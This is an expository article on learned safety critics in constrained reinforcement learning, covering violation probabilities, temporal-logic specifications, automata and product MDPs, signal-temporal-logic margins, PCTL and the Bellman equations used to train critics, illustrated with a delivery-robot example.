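# Safety value functions and learned safety critics in constrained reinforcement learning

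## What a safety critic estimates and why it is needed

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system acts, its surroundings change, and it receives a numerical reward. An algorithm then adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Designers usually have other requirements too. A delivery robot should be quick, but it should also never hit anyone, and a robot with an excellent average score may still hit someone once in a thousand trips. Safe reinforcement learning adds such requirements to the training. One of its main tools is the safety critic, a learned function, usually a neural network, that estimates how likely the system is to break a safety rule later if it takes a proposed action in a given situation.

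A state can satisfy every constraint now and still lead to a violation later. Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, give the example of a car that accelerates towards a green light, which may turn red when the car is too close to stop. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) distinguishes the safe set, the states that satisfy the constraints now, from the feasible set, the states from which the system will go on satisfying them. The accelerating car can be inside the safe set but outside the feasible set. A sensor can check whether the car is in the safe set, but the boundary of the feasible set depends on everything that may happen afterwards, and in most applications nobody knows it beforehand.

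### A robot as a decision process

Suppose a robot starts in a dry hall and must get past an electrical room, which it may enter only if it has not got wet. Two routes lead from the hall to a corridor. The robot has a 10% chance of getting wet on the short route and no chance on the long one. From the corridor, it can drive through the electrical room or around it, though driving around still carries a 2% chance of drifting in. The short route and the route through the room both save time, so a robot rewarded for speed will favour both.

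The standard model for such a task is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, the probability $P(s'\mid s,a)$ of arriving in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, a reward $R(s,a,s')$ for each transition, and a discount factor $\gamma$, at most 1, that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the probability of the next state depends only on the current state and action. For the robot, $P(\text{wet corridor}\mid\text{hall, short way})=0.1$.

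A policy $\pi$ is a rule for acting: it gives the probability $\pi(a\mid s)$ of choosing each action in each state. The value function of a policy is the total discounted reward that it collects on average from a given state onwards:

$$V^\pi(s)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t\;\Big|\;s_0=s\Big]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$. Splitting off the first step gives the Bellman equation:

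$$V^\pi(s)=\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\big(R(s,a,s')+\gamma V^\pi(s')\big)$$

This turns a question about an infinite future into a condition that links each state to its immediate successors. With finitely many states and $\gamma<1$, exactly one function satisfies the equation at every state, and a computer can find it by starting from any guess and repeatedly applying the right-hand side. Many learning algorithms use the related Q-function $Q^\pi(s,a)$, which is the value of taking action $a$ first and following $\pi$ afterwards. A system can compare these values to choose among the available actions.

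### Reward under a limit

Geibel and Wysotzki (2011) argue in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* that the obvious approach to safety, subtracting a large penalty from the reward whenever something goes wrong, leaves the designer unable to know or limit the probability of failure. They also consider it inappropriate, in a chemical plant whose reward is its yield, to count an explosion that may kill people as lost yield.

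A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) keeps the two quantities apart. Each step has a reward $r_t$ and also a cost $c_t$, and the problem, in the form that *Constrained Proximal Policy Optimization* (2023) uses, is

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t r_t\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t c_t\Big]\le d$$

where $d$ is the limit. The constraint concerns an average, and an average cost is a poor stand-in for the chance that something goes wrong. Suppose the wet robot incurs a cost of 1 for every step it spends in the electrical room, with no discounting and a limit of 0.05. A policy that breaks the rule in 4% of runs, for one step each time, has an expected cost of 0.04 and passes. Another breaks it in only 0.5% of runs but stays in the room for 20 steps. Its expected cost is 0.1, and it fails, although it breaks the rule one eighth as often.

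Many designers would rather limit the probability of a violation directly, by requiring the system to stay safe over the whole run with probability at least $1-\delta$. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a suitable choice of cost makes the average constraint imply this one, but that the two are not equivalent. In Geibel and Wysotzki's model, a run ends as soon as it reaches an error state, and it then incurs a single cost of 1. The total cost of a run is therefore 0 or 1, and its average is the probability of reaching an error state. This makes the violation probability, the chance that the system breaks the rule from a given state on, a value function with cost in place of reward and a discount factor of 1. It can therefore be learned with the usual methods for value functions.

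### "Always", "eventually" and safety properties

"Never enter the electrical room after getting wet" is a rule about the order of events, and linear temporal logic (LTL) is a notation for such rules. Fu and Topcu (2014), in *Probably Approximately Correct MDP Learning and Control With Temporal Logic Constraints*, build its formulas from atomic propositions, which are facts that hold or fail in each state (such as "wet"), from the ordinary connectives "and", "or", "not" and "implies", and from the temporal operators always ($\Box$), eventually ($\Diamond$), next and until. The robot's rule becomes

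$$\Box\,(\text{wet}\rightarrow\Box\,\neg\,\text{electrical room})$$

In words: at every moment, if the robot is wet, then from that moment on it is never in the electrical room.

A temporal-logic specification can express more than safety. Alpern and Schneider (1986), in *Recognizing Safety and Liveness*, credit Leslie Lamport's 1977 work with the distinction between safety and liveness properties. A safety property means that some "bad thing" never happens; a liveness property means that some "good thing" eventually does. In the formal definition in *Safety and Liveness* (Tripakis, 2019), a property is a set of infinite sequences, and it is a safety property if every sequence outside the set has a finite beginning that no continuation can bring back into the set. Such a beginning is called a bad prefix. The robot's path from the hall through the wet corridor to the electrical room is a bad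 prefix because the robot has broken the rule whatever it does next.

"The robot eventually reaches its charger" has no bad prefix, because after any finite delay the robot might still arrive. Adding a deadline turns this kind of requirement into a safety property. In *RECREG*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) train an agent on the Atari game Seaquest under the rule that once it picks up a diver, it must return to the surface within 30 steps. The formula contains an "eventually", but if the agent has not surfaced after 30 steps, nothing it does later can undo the violation. Specifications that mix safety and liveness can be separated into the two kinds. Alpern and Schneider prove that any property a deterministic Büchi automaton (a finite-state machine that reads infinite sequences) can specify is the conjunction of a safety property and a liveness property.

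Bad prefixes are useful for learning because they determine the step at which to assign a cost. *Synthesizing Safe Policies under Probabilistic Constraints* (Belzner and Wirsing, 2021) assigns costs this way for rules of the form "always $\phi$", where $\phi$ is a condition on single states. A transition has zero cost if the new state satisfies $\phi$ and a positive cost if it does not, so the total cost of a run is zero exactly when the run never breaks the rule. The paper then constrains the probability that this total is zero. The robot's rule also requires a state that records whether the robot got wet on the way to the corridor, since its position there does not show this. A product MDP provides such a state by adding an automaton's memory to the original state.

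### The function a critic approximates

Write $\rho^\pi(s)$ for the violation probability from state $s$ under policy $\pi$. It is 1 once the run has broken the rule and 0 once the run has ended without doing so. In between it satisfies a Bellman equation with no reward term:

$$\rho^\pi(s)=\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\rho^\pi(s')$$

This is a safety value function. Taking the minimum over all actions, instead of the average over the policy's actions, gives the safety value function for the safest policy. If the run ends once the robot is past the electrical room, the robot's whole function fits in a small table.

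| Situation and action | Violation probability if the robot afterwards always drives through the room | Violation probability if it afterwards acts as safely as possible |
|---|---|---|
| Hall, short way | 0.10 | 0.002 |
| Hall, long way | 0 | 0 |
| Wet corridor, through the room | 1 | 1 |
| Wet corridor, around the room | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Dry corridor, either route | 0 | 0 |

The entry 0.002 is the 10% chance of getting wet times the 2% chance of drifting in. In the top row, the same action in the same place is fifty times as dangerous in one column as in the other, only because the robot acts differently afterward. A violation probability therefore has a definite meaning only when the policy is specified.

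This function makes it easy to state the problem that Goodall and Belardinelli set, which is to maximise reward while satisfying the specification with probability at least $1-\epsilon$ from every initial state. For $\epsilon=0.01$, the robot can take the short way if it drives around the room whenever it is wet. For $\epsilon=0.001$, it cannot take the short way every time, however carefully it drives afterwards.

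A safety critic commonly estimates either the probability of a violation or a safety margin, a signed number that is positive when the system stays safe and larger when it stays further from a violation. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) describes a critic that estimates a margin, whose sign and size together indicate whether the system will probably remain safe for a fixed number of future steps.

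### Why the exact function is out of reach

No learning is necessary when the transition probabilities are known and the problem is small. *Probabilistic Reachability and Safety for Controlled Discrete Time Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (Abate, Prandini and colleagues, 2008) showed how to compute the probability of staying in a safe set by working backwards from the end of the run. At the final step, the value is 1 inside the safe set and 0 outside. One step earlier, the value of a state inside the set is the average final value over its possible next states, using the control input that makes this average largest. Repeating this step back to time zero gives the highest achievable probability of staying safe from each starting state, along with a "maximally safe" policy that achieves it.

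The paper's worked example is heating two rooms so that both stay between 17.5 and 22 °C for ten hours. Only one heater can run at a time, and a command to switch heaters works with probability 0.8. For each pair of starting temperatures, the computation gives the highest achievable probability of staying in range. It requires a complete model of the heat flow, the random disturbances and the unreliable switch.

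It also depends on there being only two rooms. Abate and colleagues warn that enlarging the state to handle further requirements increases its dimension, and the number of grid cells grows quickly with dimension. With two rooms, 100 temperatures per room and three heater settings, the grid has 30,000 cells. With ten rooms and eleven settings, it has more than $10^{21}$. The problem is far worse for a robot that steers by camera, since every distinct image could be a distinct state.

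The transition probabilities are often unknown as well. Fu and Topcu give the example of a robot on unfamiliar terrain, where the same command moves it differently depending on the slope and roughness of the ground. The probabilities can be estimated by counting outcomes, but this takes many observations. In Goodall and Belardinelli's analysis, a guarantee based on an estimated model holds if the learner has visited every state-action pair on the order of $(H/\epsilon')^2\,|S|\log(|A||S|/\delta)$ times, where $H$ is the number of steps within which danger must appear, $\epsilon'$ is the tolerated error and $\delta$ is the chance that the check fails. For $H=100$, $\epsilon'=0.01$ and 1,000 states, the factors in front of the logarithm already come to $10^{11}$ visits per pair. This is a worst-case bound and fewer visits may be enough in practice, but no physical robot will come close to that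 number.

### What the critic puts in its place

A safety critic replaces both missing pieces. Observed transitions stand in for the transition probabilities, and a neural network with a manageable number of parameters stands in for the table with one entry per state. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, train theirs from a bare yes-or-no signal, $\mathcal{I}(s)$, which is 1 if the state is a failure and 0 otherwise. They argue that this is a realistic thing to ask of engineers. Anyone can tell that a robot has fallen over, whereas writing down in advance all the postures and speeds that lead to a fall is hard and prone to bias. For each recorded step from $s$ under action $a$ to $s'$, with next action $a'$, training moves the critic's output $\hat Q(s,a)$ towards the target

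$$\mathcal{I}(s)+\big(1-\mathcal{I}(s)\big)\,\gamma_{\text{safe}}\,\hat Q(s',a')$$

which is the Bellman equation with a single sampled successor in place of the sum over all of them. The discount $\gamma_{\text{safe}}$ limits how far back in time a failure affects the estimates. Over many transitions, knowledge of a failure spreads backwards from the failure itself to the states and actions that tend to precede it.

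Ascari and colleagues apply the same idea to whole manoeuvres, such as "drive to the next intersection on the left". Their critic estimates the probability that a manoeuvre will finish safely, and a policy then chooses manoeuvres with low estimates less often. On the larger of two simulated street maps, a critic trained in advance kept violations close to zero. When the critic learned alongside the policy, violations were 83% lower than with a comparable method that enforced an average-cost constraint. The task was made easier by small grids, noise-free sensors and safety rules that the researchers assumed were correct.

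The idea has roots in operations research, control theory and machine learning. Kallenberg (2012), in *Derman's book as inspiration*, traces decision processes with additional constraints to a chapter of Cyrus Derman's 1970 textbook, and Altman (1999), in *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, gave the subject a unified treatment. Geibel and Wysotzki's risk function, which *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (2014) dates to 2005, was already a safety critic, though not by that name. It is a violation probability that an algorithm learns from experience, without a model, and holds below a threshold. The 2014 paper also noted a drawback, that the learner has to visit error states repeatedly to locate them. Abate and colleagues brought the exact computation to control theory in 2008. Srinivasan and colleagues used the term "safety critic" in 2020 for a deep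 network that learns about failures where they do little harm, such as in simulation, and then constrains the policy on a riskier task. Recovery RL, a method published in 2021, paired such a critic with a separate recovery policy that takes over when the critic's estimate is too high.

The robot example shows why this substitution needs care. If the robot takes the short way and drives around the room, it breaks the rule once in 500 runs on average, so a log of 1,000 runs contains about two violations. A network that fits all the other runs perfectly can still be badly wrong about the wet corridor, the one place where its output matters. The next questions are what a perfect critic would guarantee and how much of that guarantee still holds for a learned one.

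## Turning a temporal-logic specification into a probability or a margin

A safety critic learns to predict a number, but a temporal-logic formula is only true or false of a whole run. A designer can turn the formula into the probability that a run from the current state will violate it, or into a safety margin, which measures how far a run stays from violating it. Many algorithms use neither and limit an expected cost instead, which also limits the violation probability, but only under certain conditions.

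### From the formula to a finite automaton

The violation probability comes from a standard construction, and the delivery robot's rule is small enough to show all of it:

$$\Box\,(\text{wet}\rightarrow\Box\,\neg\,\text{room})$$

Each moment of a run has a label, the set of atomic propositions that hold at that moment. Suppose a moisture sensor reports "wet" only at the moment of a splash. If a robot takes the short way, gets splashed and then drives through the electrical room, its labels are $\varnothing$ in the hall, $\{\text{wet}\}$ at the splash, $\varnothing$ in the corridor and $\{\text{room}\}$ in the room, and this sequence is a bad prefix.

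A deterministic finite automaton is a machine with finitely many states that reads such labels one at a time. A transition function $\Delta(q,\ell)$ gives its next state from its present state $q$ and the label $\ell$. Some states are marked as accepting, and the automaton accepts a sequence if it ends in one of them. Goodall and Belardinelli use an automaton that accepts exactly the bad prefixes of the specification. If such an automaton exists, the specification is a regular safety property, and every safety property that LTL can express is regular. The robot's rule needs three states, with "broken" as the accepting one:

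| Present state | Next state if neither holds | If only "wet" holds | If only "room" holds | If both hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry (start) | dry | wet | dry | broken |
| Wet | wet | wet | broken | broken |
| Broken | broken | broken | broken | broken |

A dry robot that gets splashed inside the room goes directly to "broken", because "always" includes the present moment. No label leads out of "broken", because nothing the robot does later can repair a bad prefix.

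Simple rules have small automata. In Goodall and Belardinelli's experiments, the automaton for "never touch lava" has two states. Rules with deadlines need more states because the automaton has to count steps. A gridworld rule that gives the agent ten steps to get from one kind of square to another and briefly stay there needs 22 states, and the Seaquest rule about surfacing within 30 steps needs 31.

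### The product MDP

The next step is to run the automaton alongside the robot. A state of the product MDP is a pair $(s,q)$, where $s$ is the robot's state and $q$ the automaton's. The transition probabilities are

$$P^\otimes\big((s',q')\mid(s,q),a\big)=\begin{cases}P(s'\mid s,a)&\text{if }q'=\Delta(q,L(s'))\\0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $L(s')$ is the label of the new state. The robot moves exactly as before, and the automaton updates itself from the label of the place where the robot arrives. A pair is unsafe if its automaton state is accepting. The violation probability is then a reachability probability, the chance of ever arriving in a given set of states:

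$$\Pr_\pi(s\text{ satisfies the specification})=1-\Pr_\pi\big((s,q)\text{ eventually reaches an unsafe pair}\big)$$

Here $q$ is the automaton's state after reading the label of $s$. Goodall and Belardinelli prove the result by adapting a textbook theorem. The automaton is deterministic, so each path of the robot corresponds to exactly one path of the product, with the same probability. A path breaks the specification exactly when the automaton enters an accepting state while reading it, which is when the corresponding product path reaches an unsafe pair. The probability of breaking the specification therefore equals the probability of reaching an unsafe pair.

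For the robot, this gives the same risks as before. The corridor is now two states, one with the automaton in "wet" and one in "dry". Their lowest risks are 0.02 and 0, so taking the short way and then acting as safely as possible has a risk of $0.1\times0.02+0.9\times0=0.002$.

The automaton state also matters for the policy. A policy that depends only on position must choose the same route from the corridor whether the robot is wet or dry. Always driving through the room breaks the rule in 10% of runs on the short way, while always driving around it reduces this to 0.2% but requires the detour every time. A policy on the product can also use the automaton state, so it can drive through when the robot is dry and around when it is wet. It also breaks the rule in 0.2% of runs, but makes the detour in only a tenth of them.

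A critic that receives only the position has a similar problem. If all the training runs take the short way, 10% of the robots that reach the corridor are wet. Driving through the room therefore breaks the rule in 10% of cases, and a critic trained to match the average outcome scores "through" at about 0.1 for every robot. The correct scores are 1 for a wet robot and 0 for a dry one. A shield that rejects actions scored above 0.05 would stop all the dry robots unnecessarily, and one that rejects actions scored above 0.2 would let all the wet ones in. More data would not help, because 0.1 is the right average for the information that the critic receives. The score also depends on which routes the training runs take. If half of them had taken the long way, it would have been 0.05. The critic needs the automaton state as an input, or a memory that can replace it, such as the memory of a recurrent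 world model.

The product construction enlarges the state space. For the gridworld with the 22-state rule, it turns 225 squares into 4,950 states. Knowing the automaton's transitions in advance partly offsets this growth, because one observed move from $s$ to $s'$ yields a training example for every automaton state the agent might have been in. When Goodall and Belardinelli left out these extra examples, their model-free method learned more slowly and reached only a low probability of staying safe.

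### Margins from signal temporal logic

The reachability probability treats all violations alike and all safe runs alike. A robot that passes the electrical room at a distance of one centimetre counts the same as one that never comes near it. Signal temporal logic, which the computer scientists Oded Maler and Dejan Ničković introduced in 2004, makes it possible to tell them apart. Its basic statements are inequalities about measured quantities, of the form $\mu(x_t)\ge0$, and its temporal operators carry time intervals. Later researchers gave it a quantitative semantics, which assigns to each formula $\varphi$ and time $t$ a signed number $m(\varphi,t)$:

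$$\begin{aligned}
m(\mu\ge0,\;t)&=\mu(x_t)\\
m(\neg\varphi,\;t)&=-m(\varphi,t)\\
m(\varphi\wedge\psi,\;t)&=\min\big(m(\varphi,t),\,m(\psi,t)\big)\\
m(\varphi\vee\psi,\;t)&=\max\big(m(\varphi,t),\,m(\psi,t)\big)\\
m(\Box_{[a,b]}\,\varphi,\;t)&=\min_{t'\in[t+a,\,t+b]}m(\varphi,t')\\
m(\Diamond_{[a,b]}\,\varphi,\;t)&=\max_{t'\in[t+a,\,t+b]}m(\varphi,t')
\end{aligned}$$

"Always" takes the minimum over time because one bad moment breaks it, while "eventually" takes the maximum because it only has to hold once. The run satisfies the formula if the resulting margin $m$ is positive and violates it if $m$ is negative. The verdict stays the same if every measured quantity changes by less than $|m|$, so a run with a large margin tolerates sensor noise and small disturbances.

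"Dryness" is a moisture threshold minus the sensor reading, so it is negative when the robot is wet. "Distance" is the robot's distance in metres from the electrical room, and it is negative inside the room. The table gives both quantities for a robot that gets splashed and then takes one of the two routes.

| Moment | Dryness | Distance, driving around | Distance, driving through |
|---|---|---|---|
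| Hall | 0.2 | 6 | 6 |
| Splash | −0.3 | 4 | 4 |
| Corridor | −0.1 | 2 | 2 |
| At the room | −0.1 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Past the room | −0.1 | 3 | 3 |

"Wet implies never in the room" is the same as "dry, or never in the room from now on". Its margin at each moment is therefore the larger of the dryness at that moment and the smallest distance to the room from then on. The outer "always" takes the smallest of these margins over the run. The result is 0.5 for the robot that drives around the room, which is its closest approach, and −0.3 for the robot that drives through, even though that robot went a metre into the room. The −0.3 comes from the moisture sensor. If all its readings had been 0.3 lower, this run would have been at the edge of satisfying the rule.

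A weakness of margins is that the minimum and maximum here compare metres with moisture units, so the result depends on how the designer scaled them. If the sensor's readings were ten times as large, the second robot's margin would be −1. Its sign would not change, but a critic trained on the margin's size would learn different values.

Computing a margin also requires a record of the past. Taking the larger of the present distance and the lowest dryness so far at each moment, and then the minimum over the run, gives the same number. The lowest dryness so far plays the same role as the "wet" state in the automaton. The simplest rules, which require only that the system always stay inside a safe region, need no such record. If $\ell(s)$ is the signed distance from state $s$ to the edge of the region, the margin of a run is the lowest value of $\ell$ along it, $\min_t\ell(s_t)$, which is what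 most margin critics estimate.

In a stochastic system, the margin varies from run to run, and a critic trained to predict its average does not bound the probability of failure. For example, if a run has margin +10 with probability 0.9 and −1 with probability 0.1, the average margin is 8.9, but one run in ten violates the specification. A system whose margin is 8.9 in every run has the same average and never fails.

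An upper limit on the margin partly fixes this. If no run can have a margin above $B$, and failing runs have margins of at most 0, then a failure probability of $p$ keeps the average margin at or below $B(1-p)$. An average of $E$ therefore implies $p\le1-E/B$. With $B=10$, the average of 8.9 limits the failure probability to 11%, close to the true 10%. Showing that the failure probability is at most 1% would require an average of at least 9.9, so nearly every run would have to stay close to the maximum.

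### What a limit on expected cost implies

The usual constraint in a CMDP concerns neither quantity. It limits an expected total cost, and when each unsafe step costs 1, this total is the expected number of unsafe steps. Let $N$ be that number in one run, without discounting. It is never negative, and it is at least 1 whenever the run breaks the rule, so Markov's inequality gives

$$\Pr(N\ge1)\le\mathbb{E}[N]\le d$$

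A limit of $d$ on the expected count therefore also limits the probability of any violation to $d$. Because $\mathbb{E}[N]=\Pr(N\ge1)\cdot\mathbb{E}[N\mid N\ge1]$, the limit on the count is stricter than the same limit on the probability by a factor equal to the average number of violating steps in runs that have at least one.

Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023), in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how this difference affects the achievable reward. They compare two problems over a run of $T+1$ steps. The first requires the whole run to stay safe with probability at least $1-\delta$, and its best achievable reward is $P^\star$. The second requires the expected number of unsafe steps to be at most $\delta$, and its best achievable reward is $\hat P^\star$. By the inequality above, every policy that meets the second requirement also meets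 the first, so $\hat P^\star\le P^\star$.

They get an upper bound from a much looser requirement, that the expected number of unsafe steps be at most $\delta(T+1)$. Every policy that meets the probability constraint satisfies it, because at least a share $1-\delta$ of its runs contain no unsafe steps and the rest contain at most $T+1$. The probability constraint thus lies between two expected-cost constraints. For $\delta=0.05$ and 100 steps, an average of 0.05 unsafe steps per run is sufficient and an average of 5 is necessary. The gap is a factor of 100, but the gap in reward may be much smaller:

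$$\hat P^\star\;\le\;P^\star\;\le\;\hat P^\star+\hat\lambda^\star\,\delta\,\frac{T}{T+1}$$

$\hat\lambda^\star$ is the Lagrange multiplier of the strict expected-cost problem, the rate at which reward rises as that constraint loosens. When safety requires giving up little reward, the multiplier is small and the choice between the two formulations matters little. The result assumes that the policy class can represent every policy. If a neural network can represent them only approximately, the result includes an extra error term.

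Chen and colleagues also tested the two formulations on a simulated lunar lander whose speed had to stay below a limit for the whole landing with 95% probability. A policy trained without any constraint kept to the limit in 84.3% of landings. The policy trained with an expected-cost constraint did so in 89.0%, and those trained with the probability constraint did so in 93.3% or 95.3%, depending on how the algorithm estimated gradients. The expected-cost policy earned about the same reward as the 93.3% policy. Meeting the strict expected-cost requirement for $\delta=0.05$ would have ensured 95%, so training either fell short of that requirement or aimed at a looser one.

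The better of the two gradient estimates uses a safety critic, which estimates the probability that the run stays safe from the next step on, given the current state and action (1 minus a violation probability). In a navigation task with five round obstacles, Chen and colleagues estimated this probability with an S-shaped function of the distance to the nearest obstacle. The function converts a margin into a probability, and the algorithm fits its position and steepness to observed outcomes, so the data determine how much risk corresponds to a given clearance.

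*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* combines a probability bound with a margin by putting the margin inside the cost. In the basic version, a safe step has cost $-\delta/(T+1)$ and an unsafe step has cost $1-\delta/(T+1)$, so a policy whose average total cost is zero or less has at most $\delta$ unsafe steps per run on average. The modified version raises the cost of safe steps near the boundary, which encourages the policy to stay away from it. The guarantee still holds because no step's cost is lowered. Discounting weakens the guarantee. With a discount factor of 0.99 over 101 steps, a 5% limit on the violation probability becomes about 8.6%.

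### Specifications that fit and specifications that do not

The product construction works for every regular safety property, including some that LTL cannot express. For example, no LTL formula expresses "the robot reports its position at every second step", but a small automaton does. The construction also works for formulas in which every "eventually" has a deadline, because the automaton can count down to it. It fails for safety properties that need unbounded memory. "The robot never delivers more parcels than it has picked up" is a safety property because every violation has a bad prefix, but its automaton would need a state for every possible number of parcels. If the robot can carry at most ten parcels, eleven states for the counts and one for a violation are enough.

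A liveness property such as "the robot visits its charger infinitely often" needs a different kind of automaton, because it has no bad prefix and so no transition in a log can be marked as violating it. *Certified Reinforcement Learning with Logic Guidance* (Hasanbeig, Kroening and Abate, 2023) handles full LTL with a type of Büchi automaton, which accepts an infinite run if it visits certain sets of states infinitely often. The automaton is combined with the MDP in a product as before, but the learner now receives a reward for visiting those sets. Under the paper's assumptions, a policy that maximizes this reward also maximizes the probability of satisfying the formula.

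Some transitions in Büchi automata involve a choice. For the requirement "eventually always $a$, or eventually always $b$", no finite observation settles which half will come true. The automaton therefore has transitions that consume no label, and the learning agent picks one of them as an extra action to commit to $a$ or to $b$. The alternative is a fully deterministic automaton, whose size can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the formula. The construction that allows these choices grows only exponentially for a large part of LTL.

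*Logically-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening, 2018), the same group's first version, counted a policy as satisfying a formula if it did so with any probability above zero. That may be reasonable for a task that is hard to achieve at all, but it would be far too weak as a safety standard. It is usually better to split a mixed specification, giving the safety part to a critic with an explicit limit and the liveness part to the reward.

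### Probability limits inside the formula

So far, the formula has only determined whether a run satisfies the rule, and the designer has separately limited the share of runs that do not. Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) allows such limits inside the formula. For example, a PCTL formula can require that, with probability at least 0.99, the robot always stays in states from which its chance of never entering the room wet is at least 0.95. This limits how much danger the robot may get into along the way, as well as how often it fails. A robot that takes the short way and drives around the room when wet satisfies this formula, since its chance of never entering the room wet is 0.98 in the wet corridor. If it would drive through the room instead, that chance is only 0.9 in the hall, where every run starts, so the robot begins in a forbidden state.

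The policy most likely to avoid disaster can fail such a formula even when another policy satisfies it. *Synthesis of Safety Specifications for Probabilistic Systems* (Ohlmann, Hamel-de le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) gives an example with two routes. The first leads with probability 1/2 to complete safety and otherwise to a state from which disaster follows with probability 1/2, so it avoids disaster with probability 3/4. The second leads to complete safety with probability 2/3 and otherwise directly to disaster. The specification requires a probability of at least 7/12 of always staying in states from which the chance of avoiding disaster is itself at least 7/12. The first route fails because half of its runs pass through the state where that chance is only 1/2, which leaves a probability of 1/2 of meeting the requirement. The second route passes because that probability is 2/3.

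The usual backup policy for a safety critic minimises the violation probability, but here that policy breaks the specification. A single number per state is also no longer enough. *SC2* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli) gives each state a set of profiles. Each profile records, for one possible way of behaving from that state onward, which subformulas are true and the probability that each temporal subformula will hold. A state needs a set of profiles because raising one of these probabilities may lower another. The Bellman operator computes the profiles achievable at a state from the sets of all its successor states.

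Hamel-De le Court and colleagues then add a profile to the state, as the product MDP adds an automaton state. When the policy acts, it also assigns a profile to each possible successor, and the average of the assigned probabilities, weighted by how likely each successor is, must be at least the probability required now. Under the robot's original rule, a robot in the hall that has to stay safe with probability 0.998 can take the short way if it assigns 0.98 to the wet corridor and 1 to the dry one, since $0.1\times0.98+0.9\times1=0.998$. They prove that a policy that keeps to such assignments satisfies the whole formula.

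The method covers a fragment called Continuing PCTL, which Ohlmann and colleagues introduced. It allows nested probability limits but excludes "or" and "next", and it restricts "until" to a form in which the condition that held beforehand must still hold at the end. Their algorithm finds a policy that meets the specification whenever some policy would meet slightly stricter limits. For the full safety fragment of PCTL, nobody knows whether any algorithm can always decide if a suitable policy exists. If a designer only wants separate limits for separate hazards, such as 1% for the electrical room and 0.1% for collisions, linear programming finds a suitable policy in polynomial time when the model is known.

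### Choosing between them

The violation probability is the natural choice when the requirement is itself a probability, when the system is noisy, and when a violation is equally bad regardless of its length or depth. Its drawback is that it gives the critic little to learn from when failures are rare. If one run in 500 fails, the other 499 all get the same label, including those that came close to failing.

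A margin uses information from near misses, which is an advantage when failures are rare or expensive and the sensors measure distances, temperatures or forces. It suits systems with little randomness, or with disturbances of known size, where a positive worst-case margin means that no violation can occur. In a noisy system, a designer who wants a probability has to estimate how often the margin falls below zero, for instance by fitting a curve, as Chen and colleagues did. Any margin would be arbitrary for rules about events that have no natural distance, such as "never open the valve before the alarm has sounded".

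Expected cost is the right measure when harm accumulates, as with radiation exposure or minutes of overheating. It is also convenient when the available algorithm accepts nothing else. The designer can then set the limit on the undiscounted count to the acceptable violation probability and accept some lost reward. If only the first violation matters, Geibel and Wysotzki's single cost is better. The run incurs it on entering the unsafe part of the product MDP and then ends, so the limit is no stricter than necessary.

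## Choosing the Bellman equation the critic is trained on

Training moves a critic's output towards the right-hand side of a Bellman equation until the two sides agree. If the equation has several solutions, the critic may converge to a wrong one. A discount factor removes the extra solutions but changes the value the critic learns. Researchers have found several ways around this trade-off, each with its own drawbacks. For rules that need memory, "state" here means a state of the product MDP.

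### The two recursions

With $\mathcal{I}(s)$ as before (1 in a failure state, 0 elsewhere), the violation probability under a policy $\pi$ satisfies

$$\rho^\pi(s)=\mathcal{I}(s)+\big(1-\mathcal{I}(s)\big)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\rho^\pi(s')\big]$$

where $s'$ is the next state. Ganai, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write the right-hand side as the larger of $\mathcal{I}(s)$ and the expectation. The two forms agree because $\mathcal{I}(s)$ is always 0 or 1.

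For a margin, let $\ell(s)$ be the present distance from the edge of the safe region and $M^\pi(s)$ the lowest distance from now on. The lowest distance is either the present one or the lowest from the next step on:

$$M^\pi(s)=\min\big\{\ell(s),\,M^\pi(s')\big\}$$

The safest policy picks the action that leads to the largest $M(s')$. This is the discrete-time form of Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a method from control theory that solves a partial differential equation for the worst future margin. The sign of the solution separates states where the system can stay safe from states where failure is unavoidable.

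The margin recursion works when the next state is certain, but in a noisy system, replacing $M^\pi(s')$ with its average can hide a failure. Suppose the present margin is 1, and the lowest margin from the next step on will be 3 or −1 with equal probability. The average is 1, so the recursion returns $\min\{1,1\}=1$, although half the runs fail. The lowest margin over the whole run, including the present, is either 1 or −1, so its correct average is 0. Ganai and colleagues learn a violation probability because an earlier method that relied on the margin recursion was limited to deterministic policies in deterministic environments.

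*A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Rao, Jayanth and colleagues, 2026) puts an average over random next states inside the minimum and treats states with a non-negative value as safe. The example above shows that such states can be unsafe when the dynamics are random. The paper's equation also includes a disturbance chosen by an adversary, which doesn't cause this problem because the equation takes the worst case over the adversary's choices instead of an average.

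### Why the equations have several solutions

An update is a contraction if, for some fixed $\gamma<1$, any two candidate functions that differ by at most $D$ in every state differ by at most $\gamma D$ after the update. Banach's fixed-point theorem then guarantees that the Bellman equation has exactly one solution, and $k$ updates reduce the error to at most $\gamma^k$ times its initial size. The factor $\gamma$ also affects how much a small error in the equation can change the critic's values. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the discount factor serves as $\gamma$, but neither of the two safety recursions has a discount factor.

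When a robot has parked on its charger for good, its next state is the same as its present state. The probability equation then reduces to $\rho=\rho$, which any number solves, and the margin equation reduces to $M=\min\{\ell,M\}$, which any number up to $\ell$ solves. If a newly initialised network outputs 0.5 for this state, its training target is also 0.5, so training on that state alone will never correct the output.

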